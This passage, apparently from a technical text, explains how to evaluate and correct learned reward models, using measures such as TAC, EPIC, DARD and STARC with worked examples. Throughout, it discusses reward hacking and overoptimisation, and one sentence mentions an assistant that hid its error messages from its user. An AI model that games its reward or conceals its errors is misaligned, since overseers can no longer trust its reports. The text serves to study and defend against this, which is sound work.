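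Adding members to the ensemble won't fix this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. Voting among human raters has a similar limit. If all the recorded spoons approach from the front, every member of the ensemble will probably learn the same signed difference.

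An *uncertainty penalty* lowers a behaviour's score when the reward models in an ensemble disagree about it. Suppose three reward models score a familiar walk at 5, 6 and 7, and an unfamiliar manoeuvre at 1, 8 and 15. The manoeuvre has the higher average, 8 against 6. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives 2.3 for the manoeuvre and 5.2 for the walk, so the walk now ranks higher. The penalty is useful for behaviour that nobody compared, because independently trained models are likely to extrapolate differently there. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a cautious estimate of this general kind can succeed where the ordinary fitted reward fails, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

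In practice, disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is an unreliable warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Gleave and Irving, who used this disagreement to choose which pairs people should label next. The resulting reward models were no better than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan and colleagues try to stop a single reward model from relying on misleading features. An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of internal features, most of them active for every answer. Their method, BNRM, replaces these with a set of factors and computes

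$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ activates factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative. Both are random quantities with prior distributions that favour values near zero, and training balances fit to the labels against distance from these priors. A factor must therefore improve the fit enough to justify its weight, which should remove features that help with only a few labels.

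On the pairs with deliberately longer bad answers, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. BNRM was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model after labels were flipped at random, especially when 40% were flipped. In a best-of-n test, the answers BNRM chose kept a higher gold reward than those the ordinary model chose, but the test stopped at 405 answers and used only one gold model.

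The evidence from full training is weaker. The paper reports that reinforcement learning with BNRM raised average scores on eight benchmarks by 12.15 points for one language model and 6.57 for another. But the individual scores in the paper give average gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and most of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia test. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model to the same model before training 51% of the time, with 18% ties. That comparison doesn't show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have done as well.

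The method cannot distinguish a misleading feature from a useful one if both predict the labels well. One of the highly weighted factors responds to numbered steps, bullet points and subheadings, and the researchers' analysis describes it as capturing instructional style more than correctness.

### Fresh labels on new behaviour

The most direct defence is to show people what the policy does now. One comparison between a spinning arm and an arm on its target would contradict the reward model that caused the spinning. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If the designer collects new labels and refits the reward model $k$ times along the way, each round covers a distance of $d/k$, and the total gain is

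$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k .$$

The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. With $b = 0.1$ and $d = 5$, going from one round to two adds 0.35, and so does going from four to eight. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments by Wolf and colleagues that support the general pattern. Repeated refitting slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

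Given these diminishing returns, it makes sense to label the current policy's highest-scoring behaviour, where overrated answers are concentrated, along with some random samples. This works only if the raters can see what is wrong, unlike the user whose assistant hid its error messages.

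## Checking agreement on recorded behaviour

Designers often discover that a reward model is wrong only after they have trained a policy on it, and training can be slow. Teaching an agent to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days, according to Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. In a task with an environment reward, a designer can look for errors much earlier by comparing the two rewards on recordings:

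1. Collect trajectories of poor, middling and good quality that the reward model didn't train on.
2. Compute each trajectory's return under the environment reward and under the reward model, with the same discount factor.
3. Compare the two lists of returns.

The recorded behaviour has to vary in quality, because a hundred clips of a robot falling over show only how the reward model ranks falls. An easy way to get this variety is to save an agent at several stages of training. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) sorted trajectories from partly trained agents into groups with low, medium and high returns, then drew four from each group.

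### Accuracy on held-out labels

The simplest comparison is *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher return to the better trajectory. Holding out whole trajectories is safest, because a clip from the training pairs isn't new to the model even when it is paired with a different clip.

Many researchers test a reward model against held-out human labels of which trajectory is better, so errors in those labels distort its measured accuracy. If 20% of the labels flip at random, a perfect reward model agrees with only 80% of them, and a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 74\%$. Biased labels are worse, because a model that has learned the raters' bias scores higher than one that hasn't. Where an environment reward exists, it makes sense to also measure accuracy against it.

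Higher accuracy often goes with better policies. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a new training method generally raised the reward models' accuracy on four simulated control tasks, and the policies improved too. But the reward model that made Tien and colleagues' robot arm spin was 96.6% accurate.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a language model's training uses the reward model only on the training prompts and the policy's own answers, so accuracy on pairs from other sources can mislead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this with an experiment. Accuracy on a public benchmark was much worse than accuracy on examples from the training set at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model, and it even correlated negatively with the final result.

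### Correlation of episode returns

Accuracy counts a mistake the same whether the two trajectories in a pair have similar returns or very different ones. To account for the size of the returns, a designer can plot each trajectory's return under the learned reward model against its environment return and compute the correlation. Multiplying all the model's returns by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation, which is appropriate because neither changes which policy is best.

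However, the correlation can be badly wrong when episodes start in different states, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show. Their argument uses *potential-based shaping*, a way of changing a reward function without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. When the shaped rewards along a trajectory are added up, each intermediate $\Phi$ cancels, and after $T$ steps the return is

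$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode ends, only the starting state matters. The agent can't change where it started, so it has no reason to act differently.

Suppose the corridor robot starts either one or nine steps from its charger. We have recordings of two walks from each starting square, one direct and one that first steps away from the charger. The first reward model below is the environment reward plus shaping, with $\Phi = 20$ on the square next to the charger and 0 elsewhere. The second swaps the environment returns of the direct walk and the detour from each starting square.

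| Walk | Environment return | Shaped model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away, direct | 10 | −10 | 6.2 |
| One step away, detour | 6.2 | −13.8 | 10 |
| Nine steps away, direct | −1.4 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| Nine steps away, detour | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| **Correlation with environment** | | −0.84 | 0.85 |

A robot trained on the shaped model would behave perfectly, yet the model's correlation is strongly negative. The reversed model scores the worse walk higher from both squares, but its correlation is 0.85 because both rewards give much higher returns to walks that start near the charger.

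Gleave and colleagues prove that shaping can push the correlation between any two reward functions arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 in this way. The same problem appeared in their experiment with a point that moves along a line toward the origin from varying positions, where two reward functions with the same best policy had a correlation of only about 0.37. Computing the correlation separately for each starting state avoids the problem, as does using a measure such as EPIC that removes shaping first.

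### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the order of the returns. For every pair of trajectories, check whether the two rewards agree on which is better. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) is then

$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of agreements, $Q$ is the number of disagreements, $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward model, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reference. This is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

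Here are five walks by the robot from three squares away, with the returns that two reward models give them:

| Steps taken | Environment return | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | −3.0 | 2 | 3 |

Five walks make ten pairs. Model A wrongly puts the three-step walk below the five-step and seven-step walks, and ties the last two. That leaves 7 agreements, 2 disagreements and 1 tie, so

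$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{7-2}{\sqrt{10 \times 9}} \approx 0.53 .$$

Model B has the same counts and coefficient, but all its mistakes are among the three worst walks. If these were the only walks available, a robot trained on model B would go straight to the charger, while one trained on model A would dawdle.

The reference can also be a person's ranking, so the coefficient doesn't require an environment reward. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would put these in the same order. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, which places it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. Adding this policy to the comparison lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.67. Ranking only single trajectories can therefore miss a penalty that is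 too small.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if both members of every pair have the same distribution of starting states. The designer can leave out the other pairs. In the example with two starting squares, once those pairs are left out, the shaped model scores 1 and the reversed model scores −1.

### Using the coefficient to choose and tune rewards

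Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people with experience in reinforcement learning choose between reward functions. Eleven participants compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid game in which an agent has to find food and water. Everyone could see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The better reward function was the one whose trained agents spent more time not hungry. Participants picked it 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each one's coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well.

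The improvement is large, but the test favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking was based on the same game score used to judge which reward function was better. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged less than 2 points, while those trained on the better one averaged roughly 30 to 52. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people avoid terrible reward functions, but not that it can distinguish between two decent ones.

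Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task in a sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Participants saw 15 of an expert's comparisons between pairs of clips. After every change, they saw the return their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final weights touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

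The coefficient only summarised information that both groups could see, so having a single number to improve seems to have been useful in itself. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

### Training on the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into a loss, called *Soft-TAC*, that a program can minimise. They replace the count of agreements with a smooth curve, much as R4 replaces ordinary ranks with soft ones. If $\Delta$ is the model's return for the chosen clip minus its return for the other one, the loss for a label is

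$$1 - \tanh(\alpha\Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the curve switches from disagreement to agreement. With $\alpha = ½$, this equals $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label. A label's pull on the model is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the model is confident that the label is wrong. Soft-TAC therefore largely ignores extreme labels, as Hölder-DPO does.

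The researchers prove that, in the limit of very large $\alpha$, random errors don't change the best reward function. The proof assumes that every label is more likely to be right than wrong, and that some available reward function fits all the correct labels. A shared bias violates the first assumption. The limit is also of little use for training, because the curve becomes a step with no slope.

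In three standard tasks with human labels, the gains over the ordinary cross-entropy loss were not statistically significant. The success rate in Lunar Lander was 70%, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, and the average return in Reacher was −23, compared with −31. In the one-legged hopping task, the results were almost the same for both.

The gains were clearer in Gran Turismo. A program labelled the faster recorded lap in each comparison as preferred, and the reward model had to learn how heavily to weight progress along the track. It learned a weight of 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with the ordinary loss. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 270.7 seconds for their best lap, compared with 277.7 seconds for those trained with the other weight. Some comparisons contradicted the rule that more progress is better, and under the ordinary loss their large gradients cancelled those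 from the other comparisons.

Once a reward has been trained on the coefficient, a high value on the same labels is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right, so the check needs new trajectories.

### How many trajectories to use

The 2025 study also measured how much the coefficient depends on the sample. Muslimani and colleagues computed it for 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories, then on small random subsets, and compared how the reward functions ranked each time. The rank correlation was 0.80 with 10 trajectories, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that about one pair of reward functions in twelve changed order.

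The 66 pairs formed from 12 trajectories are not independent. If the reward model ranks the best trajectory last, 11 pairs go wrong at once and the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.67. Resampling whole trajectories is therefore a better way to estimate the uncertainty than resampling pairs.

Separate, noisy comparisons contain less information than a full ranking. In Ma and colleagues' system, a language model writes reward functions for Gran Turismo, and the system uses the coefficient to choose which ones to train agents with. The labels come from a vision-language model that compares pairs of trained agents. The researchers found that it took about 100 comparisons before the coefficient was clearly better than chance at predicting which reward function would produce the preferred agent. Their runs had collected at most 40, so they concluded that filtering with the coefficient had probably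 contributed little.

### Agreement on the best behaviour

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluate their reward functions with the coefficient, partly because training policies in their environments is resource-intensive. They also see it as an advantage that the coefficient covers all the trajectories, not only the highest-ranked ones. This helps in judging a reward function as a whole, but mistakes at the top of the model's ranking do the most harm because training pushes a policy toward the trajectories ranked there.

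Kharyal and colleagues' results show how loosely overall agreement can track the outcome. They trained agents with five reward-learning methods and simulated feedback, and computed the coefficient on trajectories from training:

| Method | Walking: TAC | Walking: final return | Running: TAC | Running: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 |
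| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 |
| Older rating method | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 |

For the walking robot, methods with a higher coefficient always had a higher return. For the running robot, ranking the four best methods by coefficient gave exactly the reverse of their ranking by return, possibly because the agents produced different trajectories. An agent that soon learns to run well records many similar, good runs, which are harder to rank than a mixture of runs and falls.

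For this reason, the designer should report agreement separately for the trajectories with the highest environment returns and for those with the highest predicted returns, since overrated behaviour would appear in the second group. It also helps to report how much environment return is lost by choosing the trajectory with the highest predicted return. This loss is $6.2 - 3.1 = 3.1$ for model A and zero for model B.

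Low agreement on the best trajectories isn't always harmful. Gleave and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated preferences in a maze where the agent has to get round a wall. The correlation of returns was above 0.99 on random behaviour but only 0.74 on an expert's attempts. A policy trained on that model still earned −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the environment reward. The expert's attempts were presumably so similar that small errors could change their order with little loss of return.

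### When the two rewards disagree

A low score on any of these measures shows that the rewards differ, but not which one is wrong. Ma and colleagues compared their generated reward functions with the one experts designed for GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent. Similarity to the experts' reward was almost uncorrelated (−0.18) with how well the resulting agents placed in races. In three of ten runs, the final agent placed better than GT Sophy on average.

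The designer should therefore watch the trajectories on which the rewards disagree most, and ask people to compare them without telling them which trajectory each reward favours. Suppose the environment reward gives a high return to a fast walk to the charger, and the reward model gives it a low one. If the clip shows the robot hitting the cat, the environment reward is wrong. If the clip shows nothing wrong with the walk, the error is probably in the reward model. New raters are preferable because the model may have learned a bias from the original raters, who would then repeat it in their comparisons.

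### Behaviour missing from the recordings

Two reward functions can agree perfectly on recorded behaviour and still differ on behaviour that the recordings don't contain. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward function called Mirage, designed for the same maze. It equals the environment reward everywhere except near one spot, far from the agent's start and on the other side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches the spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The correlation between the two functions' returns was above 0.99 on random behaviour and almost 1 on the expert's attempts, but a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the environment reward.

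Mixing random and expert actions produced trajectories that got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. The correlation fell to 0.94 on these trajectories. This drop is a warning, but it is easy to overlook because many designers would accept a reward model with that correlation.

Optimisation makes this problem worse because training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward model overrates, as happened with Tien and colleagues' spinning arm. Recordings of the new policy would expose such errors, but can be collected only after someone has trained that policy on the reward model.

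## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

An episode's return adds many rewards together, so a designer may prefer to compare two reward functions one step at a time. Averaging the size of their differences over many steps is simple, but it doesn't reliably show whether the two functions train the same behavior. In the corridor, the environment reward for the direct walk is −1, −1 and 10. A reward model that gives −2, −2 and 20 differs by up to 10 points per step, but a robot trained on it behaves identically. If the environment reward were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.1, its exact opposite would differ from it by at most 0.2 per step, but a robot trained on that opposite would avoid the charger forever.

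A useful distance therefore has to ignore changes that don't affect the optimal policy, namely rescaling and potential-based shaping. Rescaling is easy to undo, but shaping can make two equivalent reward functions look completely different.

### Shaping on a three-step path

As before, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ is called the *potential*. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 two steps from the charger, 20 one step away, and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct walk looks like this:

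| Step | Environment reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 squares away to 2 | −1 | $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ | 8 |
| From 2 squares away to 1 | −1 | $0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$ | 7 |
| From 1 square away to the charger | 10 | $0.9 \times 0 - 20 = -20$ | −10 |

The shaped function rewards the robot for approaching the charger and penalizes it for arriving, but the return is still $8 + 0.9 \times 7 - 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$ because the potentials cancel. Reaching the last square adds 18 points and leaving it one step later subtracts 20, and both amounts equal 16.2 after discounting.

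Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping is the only safe addition of this kind. Any other addition to the rewards will change the best policy for some reward function in some environment.

### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or *EPIC*, gives a distance of zero to reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling. It has three steps:

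1. Convert each reward function to a *canonical form*, which is the same for every shaped version of it.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over many steps. The *coverage distribution* determines which steps count and how often.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The canonical form of the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$ is

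$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently. The term $R(s,A,S')$ averages the rewards for jumping from $s$ to a random state. Under shaping, that average contains $-\Phi(s)$, so subtracting it removes the $-\Phi(s)$ from the step's own reward. The term with $s'$ removes $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term removes what is left, which is a constant.

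For the corridor, take the charger and the three squares next to it as equally likely, and let any move that ends at the charger earn 10 and any other move −1. Under the shaped function, a random jump from three squares away earns 8.5 on average, one from two squares away −1.5, and one from a random square 1. The first step's canonical reward is then

$$8 + 0.9 \times (-1.5) - 8.5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -2.75 .$$

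The same calculation for the other two steps gives −2.75 and 8.25. The unshaped environment reward leads to exactly the same three numbers.

The correlation then removes the effect of scale. Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1. The square root enlarges small distances, so a correlation of 0.99 still gives a distance of 0.07.

One could instead search for the shaped and rescaled version of one function that is closest to the other, then subtract the two. Gleave and colleagues tried this with gradient descent. On a simple task of moving a point along a line, the method gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent functions, and 25 comparisons took over eight hours. A rough version of EPIC made the same comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the reward functions would have taken over four hours.

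EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward, which can create a positive circuit in a task that ends at a goal. In the corridor, adding 3 to every reward makes endless wandering worth 20 and the direct walk 14.3. To detect this, the designer can treat the end of an episode as a state where the robot stays and receives a reward of 0, and include that state in the coverage. The added 3 points then apply only before the end, so EPIC no longer ignores them.

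### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Let $\pi_A$ be the best policy under reward function $R_A$, and $\pi_B$ the best under $R_B$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost under $R_A$ by using $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B),$$

where $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures how large the rewards are. The constant $K$ depends on the coverage. At every moment, neither policy may be more than $K$ times as likely to make a given move as that move's share of the coverage distribution. If the final step to the charger makes up 1% of the coverage and one of the policies always takes it on the third step, $K$ is at least 100. If the coverage leaves out a move that one of the policies makes, no value of $K$ works and the guarantee disappears.

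The bound is also very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can lose more than 200 points, but with $K = 100$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1,600. It is useful in practice because it guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, provided the coverage is adequate.

No such distance can guarantee the reverse, that a large value means a large loss in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same expected reward, so optimizing any reward function causes no loss.

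On a 3-by-3 grid, the reward *Dense* is a shaped and rescaled copy of *Sparse*, so their distance is 0 even though they look unrelated on a map of the grid. *Path* and *Cliff* have a distance of 0.27, although both lead to the same route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff moves up to the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid falling off a cliff with a reward of −4. A designer who trained policies only on the non-slippery grid could wrongly conclude that Path and Cliff were equivalent.

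### Distances and returns in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in PointMaze, the walled maze where they compared returns. They trained four reward models, all on simulated data. One was fitted to the environment rewards by regression and one to preference labels. The other two came from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Yu and colleagues describe AIRL as training a policy to imitate the expert, alongside a classifier that contains the reward and learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

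The table gives each function's EPIC distance from the environment reward under three kinds of coverage: random behaviour, an expert's behaviour, and a mixture that switches between the two. The last two columns give the environment returns of new policies trained on each function, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixed | Return | Return, wall moved |
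|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned functions, the two with small distances led to good policies and the two with large distances led to terrible ones. The distances were all measured in the original maze, but they also predicted which functions would work after the wall moved. No learned function had a distance between 0.1 and 0.4, so the table doesn't show how good a policy to expect in that range. Saved versions from earlier in training give some further evidence, since their distance and regret generally rose and fell together.

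Changing the coverage never altered the order of the four learned functions, and no distance increased by a factor of two or more. The correlation of episode returns was much more sensitive to coverage. By that measure, the state-only AIRL model was 22 times as far from the environment reward as the preference model on random behaviour, but only about 1.5 times as far on expert behaviour.

Even EPIC needs a sensible coverage distribution. When the researchers confined random behaviour to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression model's distance rose to 0.705, nearly matching the state-only AIRL model, whose policies failed.

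### Mirage

Mirage, a reward function from the same maze, gives more reward at a remote spot than at the goal. Its EPIC distance was 0.00005 under expert coverage and 0.017 under random coverage. The latter was less than half the regression model's distance, so a designer who used only random coverage would have ranked Mirage first. Only the mixed coverage revealed the error, with a distance of 0.397.

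With random coverage, the wide 95% confidence interval for Mirage was a warning. It ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the regression model's ran only from 0.0355 to 0.0361. Mirage's interval was wide because a handful of visits to the remote spot determined the result. An interval this wide is a reason to collect more steps from poorly covered places.

The mixture succeeded because it happened to reach the area with the misplaced reward. If that reward had been somewhere that neither the expert nor the random policy ever reached, all three distances would have been close to zero.

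### Rewards for impossible moves: DARD

EPIC's canonical form uses rewards for jumps between unrelated states, which the environment may not allow. A hand-written reward function gives sensible values for these jumps, but a learned model was not trained on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The reward model's output for that move is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages thousands of such outputs into the canonical form.

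Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or *DARD*, keeps the structure of EPIC but draws the random states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that a random action can reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one that a random action can reach from $s'$. The potentials cancel as before. A few impossible moves remain, because the last term pairs $S'$ with $S''$. If the robot steps from three squares away from the charger to two, $S'$ can be four squares away and $S''$ one, which is a jump of three squares. That is much closer to real behaviour than a jump across the whole building.

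Wulfe and colleagues isolated the problem by building a reward function that equals a shaped environment reward on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did well because they never make an impossible move. The function's DARD distance from the environment reward was 0, but its EPIC distance was 0.642 in a task where an agent reaches goals while avoiding bouncing balls, and 0.529 in a version of the robot arm task Reacher.

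Learned models showed the same pattern. These distances use random coverage, and the returns are those of policies trained on each function:

| Task | Reward function | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Environment reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| | Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Environment reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
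| | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In the bouncing-balls task, EPIC rated both learned models as nearly unrelated to the environment reward, although their policies did better than a policy trained on that reward. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the models in the wrong order, placing the preference model closer to the environment reward than the regression model. However, the bouncing-balls test favoured DARD because the researchers deliberately gave the reward model inputs that produce extreme values on impossible jumps.

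The table also shows that no single threshold for an acceptable distance would work for both tasks. A DARD distance of 0.110 corresponded to a good policy in one task, while a smaller distance of 0.064 corresponded to a poor one in the other.

DARD works with a learned model of the environment if that model is accurate. It does badly when neighbouring moves have almost the same reward, because errors in the reward model are then much larger than the real differences. In PointMaze, which has very short time steps, the regression model's DARD distance was 0.195 on random behaviour, while its EPIC distance was 0.015. Making the time steps five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

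### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from a stricter definition of equivalence, in which two reward functions must rank all policies in a given environment in the same order, not just agree on the best one. Skalse and Abate had earlier proved that two functions meet this definition exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, positive rescaling and *redistribution*.

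Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. Suppose a step toward the charger succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. A reward of −1 for both outcomes has the same average as 0 for success and −5 for a slip, so every policy has the same expected return under either reward. Rewards for impossible moves can also change freely, because those moves have zero probability.

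STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of measures that remove all three changes. The version that Skalse and colleagues tested most works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as random movement, and estimate its expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state.
2. Replace each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

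 where $S'$ is drawn from the outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$.
3. Divide all the results by their overall size, for instance the square root of their summed squares.
4. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions. With this choice of size, it runs from 0 to 2.

The quantity in step 2 is the action's advantage over $\pi$, and COACH assumes that a trainer's scores measure the same thing. If $\pi$ walks straight to the charger, a step toward it from three squares away has an advantage of $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 - 6.2 = 0$ under the environment reward. Under the shaped function, the return from two squares away is −2 instead of 8, but the advantage is still $8 + 0.9 \times (-2) - 6.2 = 0$.

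Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the first function, $\Delta_1$ for the gap between the best and worst possible values of $J_1$, and $d$ for the STARC distance. Suppose training on the second function moves the agent from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good by that function. The upper bound is then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Delta_1\,d .$$

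The lower bound guarantees a loss of at least $L\,\Delta_1\,d$ for some such pair of policies. The positive constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the reward functions. If $U$ were 3 and $L$ were 0.5, a distance of 0.05 would mean that no switch could lose more than 15% of the range and some switch would lose at least 2.5%. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

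The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions. They also concern the worst pair of policies, and training may never visit that pair.

### The case against EPIC and the case for ignoring dynamics

Skalse and colleagues mainly object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, when it should use the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose two functions give the same large, varied rewards for impossible jumps but tiny, opposite rewards for real moves. The jumps dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to zero even though the best policy under one function is the worst under the other. This argument uses a version of EPIC in which the coverage also draws states independently. If the coverage contains only real moves, the jumps affect the result only through the canonical form.

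EPIC can also be too strict. For example, a task might reward just one action in one state, with 1 for one outcome and 0.1 for another. A policy can earn more only by taking that action more often or sooner, so swapping the two amounts doesn't change how policies rank in any environment. The EPIC distance between the two versions is still above zero.

The same criticism applies less strongly to DARD, whose last term still includes some impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no bound on regret.

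The argument for ignoring the dynamics is that they may change. Suppose a locked door separates the corridor from a staircase, and a reward model has learned to give a reward of 1,000 for going down the stairs. A STARC distance computed with the door locked gives no weight to that error, but once someone opens the door, the robot heads for the stairs. EPIC can account for the error if the designer adds moves through the door to the coverage. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute STARC with the dynamics of the new environment. This is a good answer only if the designer knows what will change.

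In practice, EPIC's advantage is smaller for learned reward models, because the rewards they give for moves that never occurred in training are unreliable. A large EPIC distance could mean either that the model would fail in a changed environment or only that it gives odd rewards for impossible moves such as teleporting.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair, they found the best policy under each function, measured the regret from swapping the two policies, and correlated that regret with the distance. They also varied how the measures add up differences. The standard versions use squares:

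| Measure | Correlation with regret, standard version | Best version tested |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 |

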